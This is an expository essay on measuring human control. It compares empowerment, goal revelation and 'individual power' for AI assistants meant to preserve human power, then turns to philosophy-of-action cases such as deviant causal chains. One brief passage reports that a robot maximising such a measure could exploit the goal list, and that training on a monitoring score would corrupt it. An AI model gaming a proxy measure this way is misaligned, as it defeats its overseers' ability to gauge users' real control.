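The visitor could at least solve her problem by learning the wiring. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe another case, in which a person has a lot of influence but can't use it for any of her goals. She stands in a hall with four adjoining rooms and a board of seven toggle switches, and she wants to be in one of the rooms. At each of three steps, she can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. A robot decides whether the doors or the toggles respond to her. Once she enters a room, she stays there.

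If only the toggles respond, each step has eight possible results, one for each toggle and one for no change. Three steps give $8^3 = 512$ different trajectories, so her empowerment is $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits. But she can't enter any of the rooms. If she keeps trying to enter the one she wants, nothing changes, so the trajectory doesn't reveal her goal either.

If only the doors respond, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ trajectories and an empowerment of about 3.7 bits. She can now always reach the room she wants, and an observer can tell from the trajectory which room that was.

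These figures count whole trajectories. The board still scores higher if we count final states, as in the original version of the observer's test. In three steps, she can change any set of up to three toggles, which gives $1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64$ final states. With working doors, there are only five (the four rooms and the hall).

| What responds | Empowerment over trajectories, in bits | Empowerment over final states, in bits | Goal revelation, in bits | Rooms she can reach |
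|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toggles | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Doors | 3.70 | 2.32 | 2 | 4 of 4 |

A robot maximising her empowerment would therefore give her the toggles and block the doors. Adding toggles makes the difference as large as we like. With 1,000 toggles, the board offers about 29.9 bits over trajectories, but she still can't leave the hall.

She could use the board to signal her goal, for example by flipping toggle 3 when she wants room 3. Goal revelation would then rise to 2 bits, the same as with working doors, but the signal would help her only if someone understood it and opened the door.

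Under some conditions, more empowerment does help people get what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, prove that a person's empowerment sets a minimum for her average reward if she usually chooses the more rewarding actions, the calculation extends far enough into the future, and every state is reachable. They also assume that what she might want is spread evenly over all states of the world. This assumption doesn't hold for the person in the hall, who cares which room she is in and not how the toggles are set. If she were equally likely to want any combination of room and toggle settings, the board would serve her better, because it lets her reach 64 combinations and the doors let her reach only five.

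## Measuring control by attainment

Empowerment is higher for the toggle board because it doesn't depend on what the person in the hall might want. Another way to measure her control is to list the goals she might have and ask how likely she would be to achieve each one if she tried. This probability is the *attainment* of the goal. It is 1 for every room if the doors respond to her and 0 if only the toggles do.

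Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine these probabilities into a measure of *individual power*. They designed it for an AI assistant meant to protect the power of the people around it. The assistant needs a list of things people might want and a model of how they would behave if they wanted each one, but it doesn't need to know what they actually want.

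### Individual power

A goal $g$ is a set of states in which the person would have what she wants. Her capability of attaining it from state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if the episode has ended outside } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The average is over the possible next states if the person pursues $g$ and everyone else, including the assistant, behaves as the model predicts. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, so a goal that she is certain to reach in three steps counts as $\gamma^3$. If $\gamma$ were 1, capability would equal attainment.

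In one example, Heitzig and Potham apply this formula to a machine that can do A or B and whose user gives the wrong order one time in ten. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a machine that obeys at once gives the user a capability of $0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.89$ for either goal. If the machine asks for confirmation once, and starts again whenever the two answers differ, her capability rises to 0.96. A second request for confirmation lowers it very slightly, because the extra delay reduces capability more than the extra check raises it. Empowerment gives no reason to ask even once, because it measures only what follows from the user's choice, and the mistakes happen between her wish and that choice.

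Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

$$I_{\text{power}}(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, whatever the exponent $\zeta$. For a score of $b$ bits, $2^b$ is therefore an effective number of attainable goals, similar to the effective number of options earlier.

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions that they think any measure of power should meet:

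- Power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, and it rises with each capability. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing, and a goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which of them gives more power. Any measure that meets these conditions applies the same function to each capability, adds up the results and rescales the total.
- Taking some capability away from a less attainable goal and giving it to a more attainable one increases power. The function therefore curves upwards.
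- Discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which state gives more power. This leaves only functions of the form $C^\zeta$, and the upward curve requires $\zeta > 1$.
- If someone faces two unconnected situations and her goals combine one result from each, her powers in the two situations add up. This requires the logarithm.

The second condition is the most open to dispute. Heitzig and Potham defend it by saying that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes is more powerful than one who can choose between two coin tosses. If the two tosses have four different results between them, the second person can attain each of four goals with probability ½. With an exponent of 1, both people have 1 bit, because $1 + 1 = 4 \times \tfrac12$. With an exponent of 2, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$.

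Heitzig and Potham suggest setting the exponent $\zeta$ to 2 for reasons of symmetry. If a person can bring about any of $k$ outcomes, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits. If each outcome has probability $1/k$ whatever she does, her power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits. They describe this second case as one in which nature has all the power, and propose that its score should be as far below zero as the score for full control is above it, which requires $\zeta = 2$. The argument depends on accepting that symmetry, and their other conditions allow any exponent above 1.

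The table gives the power of someone who knows how each panel works and might want any of the four lamps, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Panel | Best chance of getting each lamp | Capacity, in bits | Power with exponent 1 | Power with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect wiring | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noisy | 0.9 | 1.37 | 1.85 | 1.70 |
| Loose wires | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| Crossed wires | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
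| Any button lights a random lamp | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

(In general, Heitzig and Potham require every state to fulfil at least one goal, including the state the person is already in, which keeps power from falling below zero. The table leaves this out, as they do when they compare power with capacity.)

Loose and crossed wires have the same capacity, but loose wires have more power because they are much better for someone who needs a particular lamp. The exponent sets how much reliability matters relative to the number of goals. A perfect panel with two buttons and two lamps has 1 bit of power with any exponent. The noisy panel with four lamps has more than 1 bit when the exponent is below about 6.6, and less when it is above that.

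With an exponent of 1, power is never lower than capacity in the table. Heitzig and Potham prove that this holds for any single choice if the goals are the possible outcomes and the person always takes the best action. One reason is that power counts the whole probability of reaching each goal, including the part that would have come about by chance. The doctor with two treatments can make recovery 60% likely or, if she wanted the opposite, make non-recovery 50% likely. Her power is $\log_2(0.6 + 0.5) \approx 0.14$ bits, about 19 times the mutual information of 0.007 bits. Halving the difference between the treatments would roughly halve her power but quarter the mutual information. With an exponent of 2, her power is −0.71 bits.

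### Goals that would come true anyway

Counting successes due to chance can overstate control when goals overlap. Suppose all four buttons light lamp 1 every time, and the list of goals is "light lamp 1", "light any lamp", "light lamp 1 or lamp 2" and "keep lamp 4 dark". Pressing any button attains all four goals with certainty, so the agent's power is 2 bits, the same as on the perfect panel, even though her choice of button makes no difference.

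*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) excludes such cases by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably.

We can detect a foregone conclusion by comparing how often an agent reaches a goal when it seeks the goal and when it avoids it. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023) uses the gap between these rates to decide which goals a learning agent can control. For the four goals above, the gap is zero. On the noisy panel, lamp 3 lights with probability 0.9 if the agent seeks it and 0.033 if the agent avoids it, so the gap is about 0.87. In three small tests, the method correctly separated goals the agent could control from those it couldn't. The uncontrollable goals involved a timer that ran regardless of the agent, a taxi passenger's destination that changed only between episodes,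 and parts of the scene that changed independently of the agent's actions.

### The list of goals and the model of pursuit

Identifiability requires a list of options, but individual power also requires a list of goals. Every goal counts equally, so splitting one goal into ten versions can multiply its contribution by ten. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score, because some goals have many more variations than others and some are much broader. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot told to maximise the measure could exploit the choice of goals.

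To avoid a separate list of goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state as a goal. In the hall, this would bring back the original problem, because her power would then equal her empowerment over final states, which is higher with the toggles than with the doors. Individual power is higher with the doors only if someone has decided that the rooms matter and the toggle settings don't.

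The measure also requires a model of how the person would pursue each goal. If we model the visitor as knowing how the panel is rewired, she has 2 bits of power. If we model her as pressing the matching button, all her capabilities are zero, so her power, the logarithm of their sum, is minus infinity. Empowerment is 2 bits in both cases.

With a model of human error, the measure can also fall when someone has too many options. Suppose each option on a menu fulfils a different goal, and a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. With $k$ options, she gets what she wants with probability $20/(k+19)$. The table uses Heitzig and Potham's exponent of 2.

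| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power, in bits | Empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.50 | 6.64 |

Power is highest with 19 options. With an exponent of 1, it would keep rising as the menu grew, but never above $\log_2 20 \approx 4.32$ bits. The best menu length therefore depends on both the exponent and how often the person makes mistakes.

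### From attainment to identifiability

If an agent usually attains its goals, an observer can usually infer them from the outcome. Suppose the agent has one of $N$ equally likely goals, and no outcome can satisfy two of them. The observer guesses the goal that the outcome satisfies, or any goal if it satisfies none. This guess is right whenever the agent succeeds, so the observer's error rate $\varepsilon$ is no higher than the agent's failure rate.

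A low error rate limits how uncertain the observer can be. As on the noisy panel, a helper could remove the remaining uncertainty by reporting whether the guess was right, which takes $H(\varepsilon)$ bits on average, and naming the true goal if it was wrong, which takes at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits. Therefore

$$H(G \mid \xi, s_0) \le H(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2(N-1).$$

This is *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory. Subtracting both sides from the $\log_2 N$ bits of entropy in the goal gives a floor on goal revelation:

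$$I(G;\xi \mid s_0) \ge \log_2 N - H(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(N-1).$$

The right side falls as the error rate rises towards that of random guessing. We can therefore replace $\varepsilon$ with the agent's failure rate and still have a valid floor, as long as the agent succeeds at least as often as chance. An agent that attains each of four goals 90% of the time must reveal at least

$$2 - 0.469 - 0.158 \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

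If the agent attains them 75% of the time, the floor is 0.79 bits, and at 50% it is 0.21 bits. The floor is zero at 25%, the success rate of a random guess, and at any lower rate.

The figure of 1.37 bits equals the goal revelation on the noisy panel, because that panel's errors are spread evenly over the other three lamps and so are as uninformative as errors can be. On the panel with a fuse, the user revealed 0.9 bits, but her success rate guaranteed only 0.53 bits.

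Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the floor in terms of individual power. Dividing $2^{I_{\text{power}}}$ by $N$ gives the average of $C_g^\zeta$, which can't be higher than the average attainment, so they use it as a cautious estimate of the success rate. With an exponent of 2, an attainment of 0.9 counts as 0.81, and the floor for four goals falls from 1.37 bits to 1.00. A higher exponent therefore weakens the guarantee without changing how much the agent reveals about its goals.

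### Why the chain runs one way

The floor is the lowest of four quantities that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put in order:

$$\text{floor from attainment} \le \text{goal revelation} \le \text{directed information} \le \text{empowerment}.$$

Directed information here is measured from the agent's actions to the trajectory. Empowerment is the closed-loop version for whole trajectories, which is the maximum of directed information over all ways of behaving. Goal revelation can't exceed directed information, as noted with the staircase light, and directed information can't exceed empowerment. On the noisy panel, all four quantities are 1.37 bits for someone who is equally likely to want each lamp and presses the matching button.

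A high value for one of these quantities doesn't guarantee a high value for any quantity to its left. The toggle board offers high empowerment, but the person in the hall produces no directed information when she tries to enter a room. Someone who presses buttons at random produces directed information but doesn't reveal which lamp she wants. The visitor at the rewired panel reveals which lamp she wants but never gets it.

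The floor calculated from individual power is always at or below the other quantities in this chain. Individual power itself doesn't belong in the chain because it can exceed the empowerment, as it does on the noisy panel, where it is 1.85 bits with an exponent of 1.

### Goals that overlap

The argument from Fano's inequality fails if one result can satisfy several goals, because the observer then can't tell which of them the agent was pursuing. For such cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a second floor from two rates. The *success rate* $P$ is how often the trajectory satisfies the goal the agent pursued. The *chance rate* $Q$ is how often it would satisfy a goal drawn at random from the list, which equals the average number of goals a trajectory satisfies divided by $N$. If all $N$ goals are equally likely, then

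$$I(G;\xi \mid s_0) \ge P\log_2\frac{P}{Q} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{1-Q}.$$

To see why, we can list the agent's goal and trajectory for each past episode. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of pairs on this list and the distribution we would get by shuffling the goals. If we then record only whether each trajectory satisfies the goal paired with it, the answer is yes with probability $P$ on the original list and $Q$ on the shuffled one. The right side of the formula is the divergence between these two distributions of answers. It can't exceed the mutual information because discarding detail can't increase a divergence, for the same reason that a coarser description can't raise the score in the observer's test.

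For the four exclusive goals with 90% success, $P = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.25$, and the formula again gives 1.37 bits. An earlier user of the noisy panel had eight goals, four to light a particular lamp and four to keep a particular lamp dark, and succeeded 93% of the time on average. Any lamp that lit satisfied four of the eight goals, so the chance rate was 50%. The floor is 0.65 bits, less than half of the 1.37 bits she revealed, because the formula uses only whether she succeeded and not which lamp lit.

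The second floor is correctly zero for goals that would come true anyway, as when all four buttons lit lamp 1 and both rates were 100%. But the floor can be positive even if the agent always fails. On the rewired panel, $P = 0$ and $Q = 0.25$, which gives 0.42 bits, because a lit lamp rules out one of the four wishes. So we have to check that the success rate is above the chance rate before taking a positive floor as a sign of success.

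Both rates can be calculated from records that show which goal the agent pursued and which goals each trajectory satisfied. Capabilities are harder to get from records because they include how the agent would have done with goals it didn't pursue. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the second floor to monitor how much the users of an AI system still reveal about their goals. They advise against training the system to increase this floor, because using the measurement as a reward would corrupt it.

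### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also calculated the quantities in the chain for the 50,000 simulated states they used to measure aliasing and ambiguity. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor from attainment 0.274 bits. The agents therefore revealed about 85% of the maximum set by capacity, and the floor was a little over half of what they revealed.

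Mean individual power, with an exponent of 1, was 1.23 bits, more than twice the mean capacity. This corresponds to attaining each of the five outcomes a little under half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for an agent that acts at random.

The states came in 1,000 groups of 50, so the researchers could check whether the same state in a group scored highest on different measures. Capacity and goal revelation agreed on the best state 57.8% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor agreed 41.8% of the time. Two random choices would agree 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile of its group for goal revelation. Agreement fell as the researchers increased the number of actions and outcomes.

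These figures probably overstate how well the measures agree elsewhere. Every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal, so no agent could have influence that was useless to it, like the influence in the toggle board example. Each agent also knew which action was best for each goal, unlike the visitor at the rewired panel.

### Possible and certain rewards

Heitzig and Potham require an exponent above 1 as part of what power should mean, but people may judge their own control differently. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, define the sense of control as how ready a person is to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. They start from the *reachability* of each possible next state, which is the highest probability of reaching it with any available action. This equals attainment for someone who has one step and always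 takes the best action.

Their measure, *degree-ℓ empowerment*, combines the reachabilities of all the next states. The degree ℓ plays a similar role to Heitzig and Potham's exponent. The measure gives more weight to states that a person can reach for certain when ℓ is above 1, and to states that she can possibly reach when ℓ is below 1. It counts distinct actions when ℓ is 1.

Suppose a player stands in the middle of a room of nine squares, and a gold coin will appear on one of the eight outer squares. In room A, each of two actions always leads to its own square. In room B, each of two actions leads to one of two squares with equal probability, and the two actions have no squares in common.

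| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the coin is somewhere the player can certainly reach | 25% | 0% |
| Chance that the coin is somewhere the player can possibly reach | 25% | 50% |
| Overall chance of collecting the coin | 25% | 25% |

The two rooms are equally good for someone who wants the most coins on average. Someone who wants a guaranteed coin should prefer A, and someone who wants at least a chance of one should prefer B. Individual power with an exponent of 2 is 1 bit in A and zero in B, so Heitzig and Potham's condition favours A.

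In the experiment, 71 people made 132 choices between rooms of this general kind. The 12 rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how predictable the actions were. Participants knew that once the coin appeared, the experimenter would pick the best available action for them, so their skill at using a room didn't matter.

Degree-ℓ empowerment best described 50 participants and predicted more than 80% of their choices. Of these participants, 32 preferred possible reachability and 18 preferred certain reachability. None was best described by a degree of exactly 1, although another 17 participants seemed simply to count the available actions. The remaining four fitted only a model that gave each room its own value.

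About two thirds of the 50 therefore had the opposite preference to the one that Heitzig and Potham build into their measure. If an assistant used an exponent of 2 to choose rooms for them, it would often pick the room they liked less. The result is evidence against treating a preference for reliability as part of what people ordinarily mean by control. The exponent may still suit some purposes, since participants risked only missing a coin, and someone choosing the brakes for a car would have good reason to prefer certainty. But because 18 participants preferred certainty, no single exponent would suit everyone.

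*An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, a longer preprint on this approach, reports that the measure also predicted choices in an experiment where people prepared to avoid punishments. In the 2025 study, participants who said they had more control over their lives tended to have lower degrees, and so to favour possibility. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that this link needs more data.

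Two earlier measures from psychology also differ in how they score the two rooms. Modirshanechi and colleagues identify Huys and Dayan's 2009 measure with the maximum entropy of the outcomes, which is the variety term of the observer's test with no deduction for imprecision. It gives room A 1 bit and room B 2 bits. They equate Ligneul's 2021 measure with empowerment, as defined by Klyubin and colleagues. It gives both rooms 1 bit, because an observer who sees where the player ends up can always tell which action led there.

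All these calculations assume that people know, or believe they know, what their actions do. Outside an experiment, they often have to work this out. The Champalimaud Foundation (2022) notes that high levels of stress, anxiety and depression often lead people to believe that their actions don't matter even when they do. Such a person might be able to attain many of her goals and still feel she had no control.

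## Control in the philosophy of action

People can also get exactly what they intended without controlling it. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) quotes the best-known example, from the philosopher Donald Davidson (1973). A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens by itself. His wish caused what he wished for, but he did not let go intentionally or control his hand.

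Such examples are a problem for the *causal theory of action*, on which behaviour is an intentional action if the agent's reasons or intentions cause it. In a *deviant causal chain*, an intention causes the intended result, but in such a way that the agent does not seem to have brought it about intentionally. As Keil explains in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Davidson required the cause to work "in the right way", but thought it hopeless to specify that way.

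In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong between the intention and the movement, but it can also go wrong after the movement. Keil retells the story of a gunman who shoots at someone and misses, but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. We might try to exclude such cases by requiring the result to come about as the agent planned. Keil objects that every course of events departs slightly from the agent's plan, and that plans don't cover every detail.

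The climber can get a perfect score on both measures discussed so far. Suppose he is equally likely to want to drop his partner or to keep hold of him. Whenever he wants to drop him, his nerves make him let go, and whenever he wants to keep hold, he stays calm and does so. An observer who sees whether the partner falls can then infer what the climber wanted, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The climber's attainment is 100% for both goals.

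The problem appears when the intentions are listed in more detail. Suppose that when the climber wants to drop his partner, he also picks one of four equally likely moments to do it. His intention then has an entropy of 2 bits, one for whether to let go and an average of one more for when. If his hand slips at a random one of the four moments, we can infer from the result whether he wanted to let go but not when, so the mutual information is only 1 bit. If he let go deliberately at the moment he had chosen, the mutual information would be 2 bits.

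### Differential explanation

Christopher Peacocke's remedy, in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), uses this kind of difference. It requires *differential explanation*, in which an intention explains the details of the movement as well as the fact that it occurred. In its strong form, the movement must be a one-to-one function of the intention, so different intentions must produce different movements. The climber fails this condition because his hand would have slipped in the same way whichever moment he had chosen.

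Differential explanation and the observer's test both concern how the result would differ if the agent had chosen differently. But Peacocke wanted to explain how intentions produce the movements they specify, whereas an observer can infer a choice even when scrambled wiring links intentions to the wrong movements. John Bishop's version of the condition, which Shepherd (2021) quotes in *The Shape of Agency*, requires that over a wide enough range of differences, if the agent's intention had been different, the behaviour "would have differed correspondingly", so each intention must be tied to its own result.

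A strict one-to-one condition requires more precision than people have. Shepherd discusses an example from Erasmus Mayr, who credits it to Scott Sehon. A baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and succeeds. If he had aimed for 69 or 71, his arm might have moved at the same speed, but he still moved it intentionally. The observer's test handles this case better because mutual information is a matter of degree. An observer might be unable to tell an attempt at 69 from one at 71 but still able to tell an attempt at 50 from one at 70.

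Mayr argues that a looser version of the condition also fails. Suppose a man can wiggle his ears but can't vary how he does it. Another man can't normally wiggle his ears, but on one occasion his intention to do so makes them wiggle by some deviant route. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and the finer details of the movement don't depend on it. We therefore can't use sensitivity to the intention to distinguish the man who acted from the one who didn't. Shepherd replies that we need to consider more occasions, because the second man presumably couldn't do it again.

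### The neurophysiologist

Peacocke himself described a case in which the correspondence is perfect but the agent's control is in doubt. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves to produce exactly the movements she intends. If she had intended a different movement, he would have produced that one instead. An observer can therefore infer her intention from her movement.

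Peacocke concluded that the patient is not acting, because an agent must originate her own actions. He therefore ruled out any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions. Jesús Aguilar, in *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, calls this exclusion arbitrary and contrasts the case with one from Bishop, in which an assistant holds together two wires that connect the patient's brain to her muscles. The chain again runs through someone else's intentional action, since her arm would not move if he let go, but it is hard to deny that she moves her own arm.

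Bishop explains the difference by saying that the neurophysiologist takes over the patient's direct control of her body, while the assistant is only part of the mechanism through which she exercises that control. According to Buckareff, Bishop thinks that how the patient moves is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist", even if he has a policy of always matching her intentions.

We can partly express this idea by measuring what each helper could do. Suppose the patient can intend any of seven movements or intend to keep still, and all eight intentions are equally likely. As long as either helper cooperates, her movements give 3 bits of information about her intention. But if she intends to raise her arm, the neurophysiologist could produce any of the eight results, so his empowerment is 3 bits. The assistant can only let her arm rise or drop the wires, so his is 1 bit. The neurophysiologist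 therefore has more power over her body than the assistant does, but this doesn't settle whether she is acting when the neurophysiologist cooperates.

People usually monitor a movement while they make it and correct it as they go. Bishop's own solution requires that if a movement involves feedback, the signal must return to the person whose intention started the movement. The neurophysiologist, unlike the assistant, prevents this because he receives the feedback and makes the corrections himself.

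Aguilar raises two objections to this solution. One is that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback to the patient. Bishop accepts that a helper can carry signals from the patient's brain to her muscles without depriving her of control, so he has no obvious reason to object when a helper carries signals back. Both brains would then receive the feedback, and the condition would no longer distinguish the two cases.

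The other objection is that feedback can be misleading. Suppose mirrors and fake images show a person a hand that she takes to be her own, and she guides her movements by what she sees. If her real hand happens to move as she intended, the match is an accident. But her intention caused the movement, the mechanism is sensitive to what she intends, and the feedback reaches her brain. To exclude this case, Bishop would have to require that the feedback come from the movement itself, and Aguilar points out that this raises difficult problems about what makes information genuine.

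All these proposals need more than a record of intentions and movements. Measures such as directed information could show whether feedback influences the patient's later intentions, but not whether it passed through another person. To find that out, we would have to trace the feedback's route, and we would still need a reason to think that some routes take away a person's control and others don't.

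If a neuroscientist ensures that someone carries out a desire that her training and habits would normally have stopped her from acting on, the behaviour may feel like acting to her. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, calls it "quasi-acting" because the intervention cuts it off from her past choices. This reason, which is based on the person's character, no longer applies if the neuroscientist produces exactly what her habits would have produced anyway.

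### Succeeding in different circumstances

Shepherd tries to explain control without deciding in advance which routes are acceptable. In one of his examples, a very poor batter called Frankie shuts his eyes, swings and hits a home run. Frankie intended to hit one, and his intention helped to cause it, but he was lucky. If the ball had arrived slightly faster or an inch higher, he would probably have missed. In Shepherd's account, agents have control if they can carry out a plan repeatedly, even when conditions are unfavourable. The degree of control is the success rate:

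$$P(\text{the behaviour matches the plan well enough} \mid \text{the plan, circumstances drawn from } C),$$

where $C$ is a suitable set of circumstances in which the agent has that plan. The plan also has to help cause the behaviour every time.

This resembles attainment, but Shepherd doesn't combine the results into one number. In his example, a darts player who aims at the bullseye 100 times hits it 11 times, comes within an inch 46 times and comes within five inches 82 times. Each figure describes his control at a different level of precision. The figures may also change with the setting. An amateur may do well in his own pub and badly in others, and an agent might succeed 80% of the time in one set of circumstances and 26% in another. Shepherd argues that averaging over all the circumstances would hide the reasons for the differences, so a person's control looks more like a chart with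 several dimensions than a single score.

The observer's test holds the circumstances fixed and varies the choice, whereas Shepherd holds the plan fixed and varies the circumstances, so the two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose a pianist has learned only one piece. She can play it on any piano, in the cold or with people talking, but if she tries to play anything else, she ends up playing the same piece. An observer learns nothing from her playing about which piece she had in mind, so she scores zero on the observer's test. By Shepherd's criterion, she has a high degree of control over playing the piece she knows. He accepts that such an agent is in a precarious position because she can't change her plan, but thinks she can still exercise control in carrying it out.

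Shepherd uses the same idea to explain what is wrong with deviant chains. An agent's behaviour is *non-deviantly* caused if the plan helps to cause it, the agent normally does about this well in such circumstances, and the causal route usually leads to this degree of success. An unsteady hand doesn't usually make someone drop something at the intended moment, so the climber's behaviour fails the last condition.

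Shepherd describes a case in which an intention reliably causes the intended outcome through random movements. An angel stands so precariously on the head of a pin that any movement will make it fall, and it has a condition that turns all its intentions into random movements. It intends to fall, with no particular movement in mind, and it always does. Shepherd accepts that the fall is non-deviantly caused, because some situations make success easy. By the same reasoning, if the climber's nervousness made him drop his partner every time he wished to, and his plan didn't specify how his hand should open, he would be dropping his partner non-deviantly. Anyone who thinks this climber still lacks control has to consider how his wish causes the drop, as well as how reliably it does.

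### Reliability and luck

Luck can also produce a high success rate. Shepherd discusses a case from Alfred Mele and Paul Moser's 1994 analysis of intentional action. Mike will win $20 if he rolls two dice and gets anything but a double six. He rolls a seven and wins. His chance of winning was 35 in 36, or about 97% (Shepherd puts it at about 92%). Mele and Moser say that Mike did not intentionally avoid a double six, because he has no control over how the dice land. They therefore require reliable control over success, not just a high chance of it.

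Shepherd disagrees. He compares Mike with Nash, a basketball player who makes 92% of his free throws. Nash can sometimes improve his chances by concentrating, but he still occasionally misses after doing all he can. Shepherd thinks we can't ask Nash to be more reliable than this, so he sees no good reason to treat Mike differently, although he admits this is unintuitive.

The observer's test does distinguish them. The table assumes that each person makes the two choices equally often and that Nash never scores when he tries to miss.

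| Person and choice | Chance of scoring or winning with each choice | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nash tries to score or tries to miss | 92%, 0% | 0.79 |
| Mike hopes to avoid a double six or hopes for one | 97%, 97% | 0 |
| Mike rolls the dice or refuses to play | 97%, 0% | 0.91 |

Nash can choose whether the ball goes in, but Mike can't choose how the dice land. This supports Mele and Moser. However, if Mike can refuse to play, he has a lot of control over whether he wins $20. Shepherd cites an objection by Joshua Gert that depends on a similar choice. Someone who triggers a device with a 92% chance of killing another person can't make it more reliable, but if it works, the killing is obviously intentional. The killer, like Mike, controls whether the process starts but not how it turns out. We have to say which choice we are asking about before we can say how much of the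 result was luck.

Ordinary judgments about intention also seem to depend on chance. Quillien's *Luck and Intentional Action* proposes that people call an outcome intentional if they see the agent's desire for it as a strong cause. When an outcome is left to chance, they see the desire as a weak cause and so call the outcome less intentional.

Mele and Moser also thought that an agent's evidence matters. In another of their examples, Ann hands out blue admission slips to men at a concert, taking them from her left pocket without looking. One slip is actually white litmus paper that turns blue when a man touches it. He ends up with a blue slip, as Ann intended, but not in the way her evidence suggested. Shepherd replies that misleading evidence matters only because plans based on it usually fail more often. But if all the slips in Ann's left pocket were such litmus paper, she would succeed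 every time while being wrong about how the men got blue slips.

### Causes that depend on the circumstances

Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) describes the general difference between Frankie's home run and a skilled player's. A causal claim is *sensitive* if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail if they were somewhat different, and *insensitive* if it would still hold. For example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle breaks. It would also have broken if she had thrown a little earlier, or if both she and the bottle had been ten feet to the right. In another case, Billy has promised to throw a rock at the bottle if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, Billy throws and the bottle breaks. The breaking depends on the scratch, but it wouldn't if Billy had stayed at home or made no promise.

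Woodward argues that people find highly sensitive causal claims odd or defective even though the effect depends on the cause. Sensitivity is therefore different from causal specificity, which concerns how many results a cause can select among. If an observer knows about Billy's promise, Suzy's choice whether to scratch her nose scores 1 bit, the same as her choice whether to throw the rock. The scores differ only in other circumstances. If a promise like Billy's is in force on one day in ten, the scratch scores 1 bit on that day and zero on the other nine. A throw that would break the bottle on nine days in ten scores 1 bit on each of those nine.

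The neurophysiologist's patient is in a similar position to Suzy scratching her nose. Her intention moves her arm only because someone else has decided to cooperate. But her movements also depend on her own nerves working, and the assistant's cooperation is just as necessary as the neurophysiologist's. Sensitivity to circumstances may explain some of our doubts about the patient's control, but it doesn't explain why the assistant seems harmless.

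### Control without alternatives

In the cases so far, the result could have been different. John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) describes a case in which it couldn't. While a man sleeps, other people carry him to a room and lock him in with someone he has been longing to see. He wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not free, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to.

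If the final state is the man's location, he scores zero on the observer's test. He will be in the room whether he chooses to stay or to leave, so the observer can't infer his choice from where he is. His empowerment is zero for the same reason. His attainment is 100% if he wants to stay and zero if he wants to leave. An observer who saw the whole trajectory could learn more, since a man who wanted to leave would try the door. But being able to try the door doesn't show that he can get out.

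The zero seems right for the man in the locked room because the lock keeps him there whatever he does. Shepherd has a further reason to deny that such a man exercises control. He regards not doing something as an absence rather than an event, so a person who intentionally refrains from leaving doesn't need to exercise any control. Shepherd would probably also require someone who intentionally omits an action to have control over possibilities relevant to it, and the man has no control over whether he leaves.

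Harry Frankfurt's example in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) poses a harder problem for the test. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. He can tell what Jones is about to decide, and if Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will make him decide to perform it. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt argued that because Black played no part in the action, Jones is responsible for it even though he could not have done otherwise.

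Jones will perform the action whatever he is inclined to do, so his inclination cannot be inferred from the action and the score is zero. The score for the neurophysiologist's patient is as high as it can be. Many people would say the reverse about who was acting, because the neurophysiologist produces all of the patient's movements, while Black stands by and never touches Jones.

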